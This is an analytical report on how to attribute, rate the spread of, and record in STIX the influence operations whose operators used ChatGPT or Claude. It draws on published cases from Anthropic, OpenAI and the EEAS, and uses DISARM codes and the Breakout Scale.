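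Smith and colleagues write that DISARM can expose "operational fingerprints". Their example is a false story from 2022 that Poland planned to annex western Ukraine. Telegram channels spread forged billboards and a fake BBC video. The analysts' codes for these included T0086.003 (Deceptively Edit Images) and T0097.202 (News Outlet Persona) with T0143.003 (Impersonated Persona). But the analysts already knew that the channels had ties to the Kremlin. These codes would have been the same if someone with no such ties had forged the billboards and video.

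A rough calculation shows how little a common technique adds. In Pamment and Smith's sample of research reports, 58% of the attributions to actors in Russia mentioned inauthentic amplification, such as fake accounts sharing each other's posts. Suppose that 50% of all other operations use it too, which is an invented figure, and that an analyst starts out thinking Russia is as likely as not to be responsible. After finding the technique, the analyst should put the probability at:

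58 / (58 + 50) = 54%

Ten such techniques would raise the probability that the operation is Russian to about 82%, but only if they were independent. They usually aren't, since an operator who creates fake accounts will nearly always give them fake identities too. A trace found in 10% of Russian operations and 0.1% of others would by itself raise that probability from 50% to 99%. A web server or tracking code that only one group uses could be such a trace.

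Operators can also copy each other deliberately. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) warns of "false flag" efforts, in which one country designs a campaign or persona to look like another's.

AI probably makes some older clues less useful. Linguistic analysis appeared in 24% of the reports in Pamment and Smith's sample, but a model can remove a foreign writer's mistakes, as the operators in the Burke case asked ChatGPT to do. Anthropic writes that in hacking, sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible, because one person with a model can now run a campaign that used to require a skilled team.

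### The EEAS figures and information manipulation sets

The EEAS recorded 540 incidents in 2025. It attributed 29% (about 157) to Russia and 6% (about 32) to China. It left the other 65% (about 351) unattributed, although these incidents showed signs of coordination with channels linked to Russia or China.

These are shares of all incidents. China Observers' *Europe's Awakening to the FIMI Challenge* describes the 29% as a share of the "attributable" incidents, but Russia's share of those would be 29 out of 35, or 83%. The article also suggests that the figures may understate China's activity, because most of the channels involved are covert. This is plausible, and a good reason not to divide the 351 unattributed incidents between the two countries in the same proportions.

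The figures also can't show how active other states are. Every incident in the sample has some connection to Russian or Chinese channels, so an operation run from Abu Dhabi or Tehran would probably not be in it.

The EEAS and the French agency VIGINUM use the term "information manipulation set" for a collection of behaviours, tools, techniques and resources that analysts presume come from the same actor, "which may be unknown". This lets them study an operation without knowing its sponsor. For example, the EEAS treats Storm-1516 as a set aligned with Russia but doesn't attribute it to anyone. It can still report that the set almost doubled its output in 2025 and built five networks with 453 websites in total.

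A set of incidents is distinct from the actor behind it. The EEAS names a Russian company, the Social Design Agency, as an operator of both Doppelganger and a second set of invented media brands. If investigators later learn who runs Storm-1516, they can add the name without regrouping the incidents.

AI developers and platforms could agree that two clusters of accounts belong together without agreeing on which government is responsible. But the grouping is also a judgement and can be wrong. The EEAS found a network of fake accounts on X that boosted both Spamouflage, which is aligned with China, and Operation Overload, which is aligned with Russia. The accounts seemed to receive lists of posts to promote, which suggests that different customers had hired them. An analyst who grouped operations by the accounts that amplified them would have wrongly merged Spamouflage and Operation Overload.

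### What operators tell an AI model

Pamment and Smith thought that platforms' technical data could rarely connect a hired firm to its client. They wrote that investigators would need outside evidence to do so, such as financial trails or private communications. An AI developer's records contain something close to private communications, because operators explain to the model what they need and for whom.

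Operators' conversations with an AI model can help identify who is behind an operation. In Anthropic's case GTG-34001, the operators repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversations with Claude. They worked from Iran, where Anthropic blocks access, so they connected through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers. An investigator with only the sign-in records might have placed them in several other countries.

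Anthropic tied the three accounts to three institutions:

- the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), part of Iran's culture ministry
- the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room in a seminary in Mashhad
- the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization

Anthropic had other evidence besides the operators' statements. Documents had the institutions' branding in their footers, and public sources confirmed the roles of the people who led the Mashhad command room. Anthropic linked the third account to a director-level official at the Bina Observatory through public sources and technical data from the account. These sources agree, which makes the attribution fairly convincing. However, Anthropic says only that the operators worked "within or on behalf of" the institutions, so some of them may have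 been contractors.

Anthropic links GTG-84002, an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, to officials in the United Arab Emirates. The central evidence in the case was a "master doctrine file" that gave Claude the same mission in hundreds of sessions, to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The file was part of the setup for "Deadshot", a Claude-based persona that a single operator ran on a private platform. The operator also ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, set up a front organisation that copied a real Swiss one, and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament.

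The doctrine file named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work, and Anthropic found that the operator had paid for the network of accounts. Anthropic links the operation to UAE government officials "with high confidence" and calls it "UAE-directed" in the heading.

The published evidence supports the link better than it supports the heading. A consultant hoping for a contract might also write a file meant for senior officials. Anthropic may well have evidence against this that it chose not to publish, but readers can't tell. The report also gives no confidence level for the Iranian case, where the public evidence is stronger.

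### How this evidence could mislead

People don't always tell a chatbot the truth. A user who claims to work for the police may be trying to get past a refusal, and one who claims to work for a ministry may be boasting. Statements made in passing are more credible. For example, an employee who asks for a report with their department's name in the footer needs the name to be right in order to use the report. Even so, a footer Claude wrote on request shows only what the user asked for.

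Operators probably write freely because they assume nobody else is reading. Published reports that quote them may change that assumption, and a careful operator could then mention a rival government's ministry every few sessions to mislead investigators.

Contractors also complicate attribution because they can know a state's priorities, use its vocabulary and write documents for its agencies without belonging to any of them. In GTG-14010, a surveillance case, the operator worked in Chinese, tried to recruit people to inform on Uyghur fighters in Syria, and drafted bids to sell surveillance systems to Chinese government offices. Anthropic judged "with low confidence" that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security and not part of the agency itself. This wording is useful because readers can see which part of the attribution is uncertain.

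Accounts also don't always correspond to individual people. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts, while the MEK's operators shared one agent platform. In one of Anthropic's hacking cases, criminals used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks, so attributing that activity to the account's owner would have meant accusing the victim.

### Published methods and scales of confidence

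The best-known method for attributing influence operations is Pamment and Smith's. They sort the considerations into four types:

- technical evidence, such as domain ownership and internet addresses
- behavioural evidence, such as posting patterns and techniques
- contextual evidence, such as the messages, their timing and who benefits
- a legal and ethical assessment of whether to name anyone

Each type of evidence can come from open, proprietary or classified sources, which gives a grid of 12 cells. An organisation can show which cells its judgement relies on without publishing the underlying data. DISARM codes belong under behavioural evidence. A conversation in which an operator names an employer is proprietary evidence, but it doesn't fit neatly under any of the types, so a record should list operators' own statements separately.

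Microsoft uses a version of this grid without classified sources and applied it to an operation against the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, according to the Psychological Defence Research Institute's *Attribution framework used by Microsoft*.

Pamment and Smith also reviewed 59 reports on influence operations. Of these, 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited somebody else's, and another ten added their own evidence to somebody else's. Pamment and Smith call the borrowed attributions "inherited", since most go back to a platform whose data the researchers never saw. Several reports may therefore name the same culprit because of one decision at Facebook. Only ten of the 59 reports stated a confidence level, and none stated a low one.

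Microsoft defines three levels of confidence. High confidence generally requires high-quality information, and the judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or not corroborated enough for a higher rating. Low confidence means the information is questionable, fragmentary or from doubtful sources.

These levels describe the quality of the information, not the probability that the judgement is true. Smith and colleagues put both on one scale from 0 to 100. In their comparison table, a score of 70 is "high" in Microsoft's model but "medium" in STIX, a data format for sharing threat information. Microsoft's own paper gives no percentages. Smith and colleagues conclude that organisations can use any scale as long as they define each grade, which seems right.

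Their main worked example covers posts from the second half of 2023 about corruption in Ukraine. They rate the technical evidence moderate to high and the behavioural and contextual evidence high. They conclude "with high confidence" that Russia's involvement was somewhere between shaping and coordinating the operation. They state that they had no payment records or contracts.

The format is good, but part of the reasoning is circular. The analysts chose the incidents partly because the messages matched Kremlin propaganda, then counted that match as contextual evidence of Russian involvement. The posting patterns are more persuasive. Several Telegram channels reposted the same content within one to three minutes, and 11 accounts posted 19 nearly identical comments that matched templates from a channel called Digital Army of Russia.

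### OpenAI's report on American data centres

In June 2026 OpenAI reported two Chinese campaigns about American technology policy. In the first, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon", operators asked ChatGPT for comments and cartoons blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, then posted them on X. In the second, "Tech and Tariffs", operators criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected this campaign to X accounts that falsely claimed somebody had stolen their ChatGPT data.

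OpenAI has a stake in this debate because it needs data centres and gains if people associate opposition to them with a foreign government. In its report, OpenAI calls AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the finding echoed recent rhetoric from others in the industry.

OpenAI's interest in the conclusion doesn't make it false, and the company included facts that weaken the political case. It called the debate legitimate and found that most of the posts got little or no visible engagement.

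The evidence for a Chinese origin is reasonable. In both campaigns, the operators wrote in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs. OpenAI thinks the first group likely worked at a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. The group had uploaded a report on its methods for influencing opinion and avoiding detection. OpenAI doesn't name the company or give evidence linking it to those clients. In the second campaign, the operators used terms typical of China's public security system, and one called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for paid or coordinated commenters. OpenAI says it couldn't establish which institution they belonged to.

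The connection to the false claims about stolen data is weaker. None of the accounts making those claims appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI relied on their behaviour. For example, one of them reposted a ChatGPT-written post from the campaign, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. A hired network like the one that boosted both Spamouflage and Overload could produce the same pattern while working for two separate customers.

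Outsiders can check very little of this. They can compare the screenshots with any archived copies of the posts, and look for the patterns of reposting. X appears to have suspended the accounts that quoted the shared post, independently of OpenAI. The suspensions support the claim that the accounts were fake, but not the claim that they were Chinese. Only OpenAI has the prompts, the sign-in data and the uploaded report.

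The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) reported that independent researchers considered the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin. Experts who spoke to WIRED for *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* thought any foreign interference was probably just adding to existing tensions. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the operators exploited existing concerns.

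Others quickly dropped OpenAI's hedges when they retold the story. OpenAI wrote that the first group "likely originated in China" and likely worked for a private company with provincial clients, though its heading for the case was "PRC-origin", without the "likely". *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, described the group as operators "working on behalf of Beijing". On the day OpenAI published, Representative John Moolenaar said that the Chinese Communist Party "exploits our openness", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026).

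### Fields for an attribution

A shared record should make this kind of drift less likely by keeping each part of the judgement separate. The table lists seven proposed fields, filled in from what the companies published.

| Field | Iran: Bina Observatory account (GTG-34001) | UAE (GTG-84002) | Data Center Bandwagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level reached | State institution | Government officials | Company for hire, not named |
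| State's role | Executed or ordered | Ordered or executed, going by Anthropic's heading | Ordered, if the clients asked for this campaign |
| Confidence | Not stated | High | "Likely" |
| Type of evidence | Operator's statements, account data, public sources | Doctrine file, funding of the accounts | Language, VPNs, uploaded report |
| Who made the judgement | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which needs data centres |
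| Alternatives considered | None published | None published | None published |
| Aliases | None published | None published | None published |

A report should state its confidence in each level separately, because a single "likely" would hide how much less certain the last level is than the first. Suppose OpenAI were 80% sure that the first group worked from China, 80% sure that they worked for a private company if that was true, and 80% sure that the company's government clients had ordered the campaign if both were true. The probability that all three were true would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

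The field for who made the judgement should also record whether the organisation reached it independently or took it from another source, and any interest the organisation has in the outcome. Where that interest is strong, as in OpenAI's case, a second organisation should check the judgement against its own data. X could check the accounts, and another AI developer could look for the same operators among its own users.

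None of the three cases includes alternative explanations, though each would take one sentence. For the UAE case, Anthropic could write that it considered whether a consultant was working without instructions, and why it rejected that explanation. An analyst who can't rule out the alternative should lower the confidence or make the attribution at a lower level. Other companies can still act on a record that identifies only the accounts.

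Aliases are necessary because each organisation names actors in its own way. The EEAS lists Matryoshka as an alias of Operation Overload, CopyCop and False Façade as aliases of Storm-1516, and the Pravda network as an alias of Portal Kombat. Translation adds more variants. The EEAS uses the name "Russian Foundation to Battle Injustice", while Smith and colleagues call the same organisation the "Foundation for Combating Repression" because they consider it a better translation of the Russian. A search for one name would miss reports that use only the other.

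For each other name linked to an operation, the record should include the organisation that uses it and whether the two names cover exactly the same activity, overlap, or are only possibly related. An X account in "Tech and Tariffs" posted images of the Philippine president that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation, "Nine-emdash Line", had also shared. OpenAI did not consider this enough to prove a connection, so the record should list "Nine-emdash Line" as "possibly related" and not as an alias.

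## Recording how far an operation spread

In August and October 2026, OpenAI exposed the International Burke Institute and the Social Research Center, two self-styled research organisations that operators in Russia used as fronts. An analyst would give both operations many of the same DISARM codes, because the codes record what operators did, regardless of how many people noticed. But OpenAI placed the Burke operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale and the Social Research Center operation in Category Five, the highest rating it has given so far.

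Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale before joining OpenAI, argued in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) that investigators can't measure changed beliefs while an operation is running. But they can track whether content reaches people, which has to happen before it can change their minds. They first look for the insertion point, where the operators planted the content, and then for breakout moments, when the message spreads organically to a new community.

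| Category | Condition | Evidence an analyst needs | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | Posts on one service that don't spread beyond the first community | A Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | One platform with breakout, or several without | Real users elsewhere on the platform reacting, or the operation's own accounts on several services | Spamouflage, whose hundreds of accounts on three platforms drew reactions only from each other |
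| Three | Breakouts on several platforms | Real users in new communities spreading the message on more than one service | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
| Four | Breakout into mainstream media | A news report or an embedded post | An Iranian operation whose false story about Qatar's World Cup Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Amplification by a celebrity or politician | A public statement that repeats the message | Donald Trump's 2016 claim, earlier promoted by Sputnik, that Google was hiding bad news about Hillary Clinton |
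| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | A decision that followed from the operation, or the call itself | Russia's hack of the Democratic National Committee, after which its chair resigned |

The volume of posts doesn't affect the category, so an operation with 15,000 tweets can still be Category One. Nimmo distrusted large totals, such as the 126 million Americans who may have seen Facebook posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts. That figure covered only Facebook and didn't measure whether the posts had any effect.

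An operation can be in Category Two either because it uses more than one platform or because real users outside the first community react to it on a single platform. If the railway agency had only its sixty Facebook profiles and no real users outside the first community reacted, it would be in Category One. Opening a Telegram channel would move it up to Category Two, even if it reached no more voters. An operation would also be in Category Two if thousands of real Facebook users shared its posts, so a report should state which condition the operation met as well as the category number.

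Each rating describes an operation at one moment, and it can change as the operation does. By Nimmo's account, the Internet Research Agency reached Category Six in 2016 but by October 2019 was active on a single platform with limited breakout. A rating can also change because investigators reconsider the evidence. OpenAI (2025) had first put "Stop News" in Category Three, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships". A year later, the operation's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them. Anvilogic (2025), a security company, reports that the new rating was Category Two.

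### Dark Clark

OpenAI named the operation behind the Social Research Center "Dark Clark", after the centre's invented leader, Mia Clark. The centre employed real researchers in Latin America, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre produced more than 60 articles, many with original research.

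The high rating came from the operators' hoaxes, though, not the centre's articles. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) describes the cases in Ecuador and Bolivia, and NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) covers the one in Peru.

| Hoax | Public reaction | Category it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador: a TikTok video claimed that the government used shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine | A fact-check by Lupa Media in March | Four, if a fact-check counts as media coverage |
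| Bolivia: in a fake audio clip, a water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz | An official denial during the protests in May | Five, if a denial counts as amplification |
| Peru: a fake email from Lima's education authority told schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews | Reports in the Peruvian and Polish press; a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters | Five, or perhaps Six |

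NPR links the rating to the Polish politician's response. The press reports and that response are public, so anyone can check them. The claim that the email caused the school event has the weakest support, because the main published evidence for it is the operators' own report to their superiors. OpenAI warns that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". They could have read about the event in a newspaper and claimed it. A copy of the email from one of the schools would largely settle the question.

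If the email did cause the event, Category Six is also defensible. Nimmo's definition includes "some other form of concrete action", and a school that changes its programme because of a forged instruction has arguably taken one. The definition doesn't require a government decision, though OpenAI may have reserved the category for those.

Official denials are also a problem for the scale. In a footnote, Nimmo says that a breakout may be positive, negative or neutral, since even critical coverage can bring an operation to new audiences. By that rule, a minister who refutes a rumour on television could raise its category. The Bolivian government probably had little choice but to issue a denial, because people in La Paz needed to know whether they would have water. A record should therefore show whether a public figure endorsed, repeated or denied the claim.

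The Category Five rating also doesn't show that AI made the operation successful. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports. They did have it write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), but in most cases OpenAI didn't see its models producing campaign content. A researcher who used breakout ratings to measure the danger from AI would give Dark Clark far too much weight.

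### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation in the same report, "Bogus Bylines", used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to pitch them to editors under seven invented names. About a dozen online outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of social media comments. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two.

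Separate ratings are useful here because a single rating would have hidden how differently the two methods worked. Johnson reports only the rating of 4, as many readers would.

The number of people who read the articles is harder to estimate. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but most of an outlet's followers don't see any given article. The articles often drew few comments or reactions, but they may still have had readers, since most people who read a foreign policy essay never comment. The outlets have the page views and could publish them.

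The Category Four rating also depends on what counts as mainstream media. In his 2020 paper, Nimmo limited traditional media to organisations that publish mainly offline, such as newspapers and broadcasters, and required the content to appear in their main form of publication. Read literally, this definition would exclude most online magazines. OpenAI's broader reading makes sense in 2026, but an analyst using Nimmo's definition could put the same articles in a lower category.

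The outlets also differed in how much they checked before publishing. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 of the articles, according to NBC News figures that NPR cites. Another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site, where, much as on social media, anyone can sign up and post without staff reviewing it first.

OpenAI says that, of the 30 covert operations it has exposed, those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is plausible, but the scale can't be used to test it, because an operation reaches Category Four by getting into mainstream media. Testing it would require readership figures.

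AI may have helped get the Iranian articles published. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made them read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish. But KQED reported that Nimmo told reporters in 2024 that AI doesn't solve an operator's main problem, distribution. Both can be right, since better English helps persuade an editor to run an article but does little to spread posts from a fake account with no followers.

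### Do OpenAI and Anthropic rate alike?

The two companies seem to agree on how to rate operations that nobody noticed. Anthropic put the Kenyan operation in the lowest category. OpenAI also rated its June case about American data centres Category One, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*. OpenAI had found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". These are the easiest cases to rate, so the agreement is weak evidence that the companies would agree on others.

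Spread is much harder to record in Anthropic's case GTG-24015, in which four people used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media. The post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text had about 2,000 views, but Anthropic couldn't determine the total audience. Searching for exact matches finds only unedited text, so it misses drafts that editors rewrite or read out on air. The 2,000 views are therefore a minimum, and the true figure could be many times higher.

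Two careful analysts could also give this case very different categories. Nimmo describes an earlier false story, about a Russian jet disabling an American warship, as breaking out into traditional media when the Russian state channel Zvezda picked it up from a website. An analyst who followed that example would put a Claude-written item in Category Four as soon as a state broadcaster aired it. But the operators in GTG-24015 were preparing material for these outlets, so publication there is the insertion point, and an item breaks out only if an outlet they don't control picks it up. The second reading is better, because the first would put everything a state broadcaster airs in Category Four from the start.

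It is also unclear whether OpenAI considers audience size in its ratings. "Stop News" had about 1,900 followers each on YouTube and TikTok. The Burke operation's Telegram channels each had at least five times as many, and OpenAI rated that operation one category higher. Nimmo's definitions don't count followers of an operation's own channels as a breakout, so if follower counts explain the higher rating, OpenAI is using a criterion outside the scale. The scale also has no "lower end" of a category. The companies could fix most of this with a page of shared rules on which outlets count, how to treat denials and whether followers matter.

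### Fields for reach

Until such rules exist, a record needs enough information for someone else to redo the rating. As with the AI role, each set of fields should describe one activity:

| Field | Dark Clark: Peruvian school hoax | Bogus Bylines: articles | GTG-24015: Sputnik Africa post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category and condition met | Five; a politician responded | Four; media outlets published the articles | Disputed; depends on whether Sputnik is the insertion point |
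| Evidence | Press reports and the politician's response; the operators' claim about the email | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | Exact text match; about 2,000 views |
| Date | Events from May to July 2026; rating published 8 October | Articles from July 2025 to October 2026; rating published 8 October | Report published September 2026; date of the view count not stated |
| Who measured | OpenAI, partly from the operators' reports | OpenAI | Anthropic |
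| Spread not visible | How many schools acted on the email | Readers per article | Edited drafts, broadcasts and other outlets |

The evidence field needs the same "observed" and "claimed" labels as the field for published content. Operators' internal reports count only as claims, but they are valuable because they list events that investigators can look for in the press.

The date matters partly because publishing a report changes how far an operation spreads. After 8 October, NPR and other outlets described both operations to audiences that had never heard of them. If negative coverage counts as a breakout, almost any operation that makes the news could get a higher rating because it was exposed. A rating should therefore cover only the period before publication, with later coverage listed separately.

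The last field matters most when different organisations combine their records. A platform that reads "edited drafts not visible" knows it could search for near matches. Without this field, a reader could easily mistake 2,000 views for the whole audience.

### Changed beliefs and harm to individuals

These fields don't show whether an operation changed anyone's mind. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and invited one side to bring guns. Nimmo puts this in Category Six because of the risk of violence. Fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim rally and about 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt. Investigators don't know whether the organisers wanted a fight or just a crowd, so they can't say whether the plan failed.

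Measuring changed beliefs would normally take repeated polls before, during and after the operation, and investigators rarely find an operation before it starts. Polls also can't isolate the cause. If support for the railway fell by five points while the agency was posting, the cause might be the comments or a rise in the estimated cost. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, wrote that effects are hard to measure even when the evidence of an operation is clear. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, still treats the influence of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question. A record should leave the effect as "unknown" unless somebody has measured it, even if the operation is in a high category.

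The scale also works badly for operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits operations that try to go viral but is limited for others. For example, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement in OpenAI's February report documented a plan to fake a dissident's death with a false obituary and gravestone images. Matching rumours later appeared on Chinese-language platforms, according to NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help*. Such rumours could terrify the dissident's family even if only a few hundred people saw them.

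The MEK operators used private messages to talk to people in an activist's name, so the conversations might never break out, but they produced psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. A low category would be accurate for both cases, but anyone who used it to decide which cases to deal with first would put these two near the bottom of the list. The record therefore needs a separate entry for harm to particular people, with its own evidence and no score for reach.

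## Encoding the report so that other systems can read it

The report on the Malaysia case now has DISARM codes and AI fields, but an investigator at X would still have to read it and copy the details into X's own tools by hand. When reporting cyberattacks, security companies avoid this work by using STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a data format that software at different organisations can read. OASIS, an international standards body, adopted version 2.1 in June 2021. The corrections in OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* (2025) don't change what software must do to comply.

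Before STIX, security professionals modelled the same behaviour in different ways and had trouble getting their programs to exchange data about it (FDD, 2024). People who investigate influence operations are at roughly that stage now.

### The parts of a STIX record

A STIX record is a network of objects and the links between them. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) defines these main parts:

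- **Domain objects** hold an analyst's conclusions. There are 19 types, including threat actor, campaign, attack pattern, indicator and report.
- **Observable objects** hold facts that anyone with access could check, such as a domain name, a web address or a user account. There are 18 types.
- **Relationships** link two objects, for example a campaign that "uses" an attack pattern.
- **Sightings** record that somebody saw something, with dates and a count.
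- **Markings** state who may see an object or a single field.
- **Extension definitions** describe fields or object types that STIX lacks.

A "bundle" combines all of these into one JSON file. JSON is a plain-text format of labelled values that nearly every programming language can read.

Sightings are particularly well suited to exchanges between an AI developer and a platform. Suppose Anthropic shares an indicator for the domain of Malaysia Pulse, and X finds 300 posts that link to it. X can send back a sighting that points to Anthropic's indicator and gives the count and the dates, without writing its own report. A careless recipient could mistake the number of posts for a measure of reach, though. If X disagreed with Anthropic about who was responsible, it could attach an "opinion" object to the attribution.

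Producers used to add custom fields to STIX more or less as they liked. OASIS now discourages this and wants them to publish an extension definition, so that a recipient can look up what an unfamiliar field means.

### DISARM in object types made for ATT&CK

DISARM techniques fit easily into STIX because STIX has an object type, the attack pattern, for describing how somebody attacks. The DISARM Foundation publishes its whole list of techniques as a STIX file, so an analyst only has to link a campaign to the right objects.

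STIX has no standard object for a tactic. MITRE created a custom one for ATT&CK, called "x-mitre-tactic", and the DISARM Foundation used it in its 2022 file. The file also assigns every technique to a phase of a sequence named "mitre-attack". Software that can draw ATT&CK as a grid of tactics and techniques can therefore draw DISARM with little extra work.

The borrowed types fit badly in places. ATT&CK lists the operating systems on which a technique works, and DISARM's file fills in this field too. It lists Windows, Linux and Mac for T0002 Facilitate State Propaganda, although this technique means organising citizens around pro-state messaging and doesn't depend on an operating system. These entries are harmless, but a change to the source field is more likely to cause errors. In 2022 the file gave "DISARM" as the source of each code, and by 2024 it gave "mitre-attack". A program that relied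 on this field would look for T0002 in ATT&CK's list instead of DISARM's.

A bigger problem is that software usually matches STIX objects by their identifiers, which are long random strings, and DISARM's have changed. T0002's identifier changed between 2022 and 2024. Between March and August 2024, DISARM (2024) also gave new identifiers to two tactics, Establish Assets and Maximise Exposure, without renaming them. It deleted T0009 Create Fake Experts from the file. Marking it as revoked, which STIX allows, would have left older records with an object to refer to.

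The technique objects don't include the DISARM version either. In both the March and August files, their version number is "2.1", which looks like the STIX version, while DISARM went from 1.4 to 1.5. A record should therefore include each code and the DISARM version as plain text, and recipients should match on those.

### The Malaysia case as a record

This table shows where each part of the Malaysia case would go:

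| Part of the case | Where it goes in STIX | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri | Threat actor | Existing object, though the suggested actor types don't include a company for hire |
| Case GTG-84005 | Campaign, linked to BBS by "attributed-to" | Existing object |
| Malaysia | Location, linked by "targets" | Existing object |
| The 15 DISARM codes | Attack patterns, linked by "uses" | Existing objects from DISARM's file |
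| Domain of Malaysia Pulse | Domain name, plus an indicator that tells other systems to search for it | Existing objects |
| Fake accounts on X | User accounts | Existing object |
| Confidence in the link to BBS | A number from 0 to 100 on the "attributed-to" link | Existing field, left empty here |
| Claude | Tool, linked by "uses" | Existing object for the model's name and version |
| The other AI fields | Nowhere | Needs an extension |
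| Whether the operators planned, drafted or published something | Nowhere | Needs an extension |
| Malaysia Pulse as a news outlet with invented reporters | Nowhere | Needs an extension |
| Breakout Scale category and the condition met | Nowhere | Needs an extension |

The confidence field is empty because Anthropic described the links to BBS as clear but gave no number. An analyst who converted that wording into a score of 85 would be making up the number, and the next recipient couldn't tell. Anthropic's wording can go in the link's description.

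The AI fields belong on the link between the campaign and a technique. They can't go on the technique itself, because everybody who uses DISARM shares that object. Putting them on the campaign would be wrong too, since the values differ between activities. One of the examples that OASIS includes in the standard adds properties to a relationship in just this way. For the rewritten news articles, the link could look like this, with readable labels in place of the identifiers and some required fields left out:

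```json
{
  "type": "relationship",
  "relationship_type": "uses",
  "source_ref": "campaign: GTG-84005",
  "target_ref": "attack-pattern: Plagiarise Content",
  "description": "A program collected Malaysian news and had Claude rewrite it.",
  "extensions": {
    "extension-definition: AI use": {
      "extension_type": "property-extension",
      "activity": "Malaysia Pulse articles",
      "disarm_code": "T0084.002",
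      "disarm_version": "1.6.1",
      "ai_role": ["edit"],
      "autonomy": "batch",
      "access_route": "unknown",
      "other_models": "unknown",
      "response": "complied",
      "link_to_published_content": "unknown",
      "uplift": "unknown"
    }
  }
}
```

The "activity" label groups related codes, such as the two for the invented reporters (T0097.102 and T0143.002). Without it, a recipient would get 15 separate codes and have to guess which ones describe the same thing.

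Software that doesn't support the extension can still show that the campaign plagiarised content, but it will probably skip the AI fields. The most important fact is therefore worth repeating in the description, where a person will see it.

### DISINFOX and its exchange with OpenCTI

DISINFOX, the tool for storing coded incidents, is probably the most complete test so far of DISARM in STIX. Sánchez González, Pastor Galindo and Ruipérez-Valiente (2025), in *DISINFOX*, describe how a user fills in a form with an incident's name, description, date, target countries, actors and DISARM techniques. The software then converts the form into four kinds of STIX object:

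| In DISINFOX | In STIX | Link from the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Intrusion set | |
| Actor | Threat actor | attributed-to |
| Technique | Attack pattern | uses |
| Country | Location | targets |

An intrusion set is an odd choice for an incident, because security analysts normally use it for a body of activity that they track over time, much as the EEAS tracks Storm-1516. DISINFOX also encodes the single false story about resold French howitzers as an intrusion set, so an organisation that imported both would have a story and a long-running operation filed as the same type of object. STIX has an incident object, but in version 2.1 it holds little beyond a name and a description.

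The test used 118 incidents from the election campaigns tagged at Columbia, the DISARM Foundation's own repository and cases the researchers coded themselves. The team wrote a connector, a small program that fetches records for OpenCTI, an open-source platform where organisations store and analyse threat information. The connector fetched everything in DISINFOX on its first run and only what had changed on each later run. OpenCTI imported the records without further conversion.

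One incident report covers false claims about the massacre in Bucha, Ukraine, in April 2022, and lists at least 12 techniques. OpenCTI displayed them on the DISARM grid and summarised the incident under four headings, with Russia as the adversary, Ukraine as the victim and the techniques as capabilities. The fourth heading, infrastructure, was empty because the DISINFOX form has no field for domains or accounts.

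The test showed that DISARM-coded incidents can go into a mature security platform without anybody retyping them. But the same team supplied the incidents, designed the data model, wrote the connector and ran the copy of OpenCTI that received the records. Sharing is hard mainly because organisations make different choices, and this test involved only one organisation. The researchers also didn't test whether analysts could learn more from the combined records than from the separate ones.

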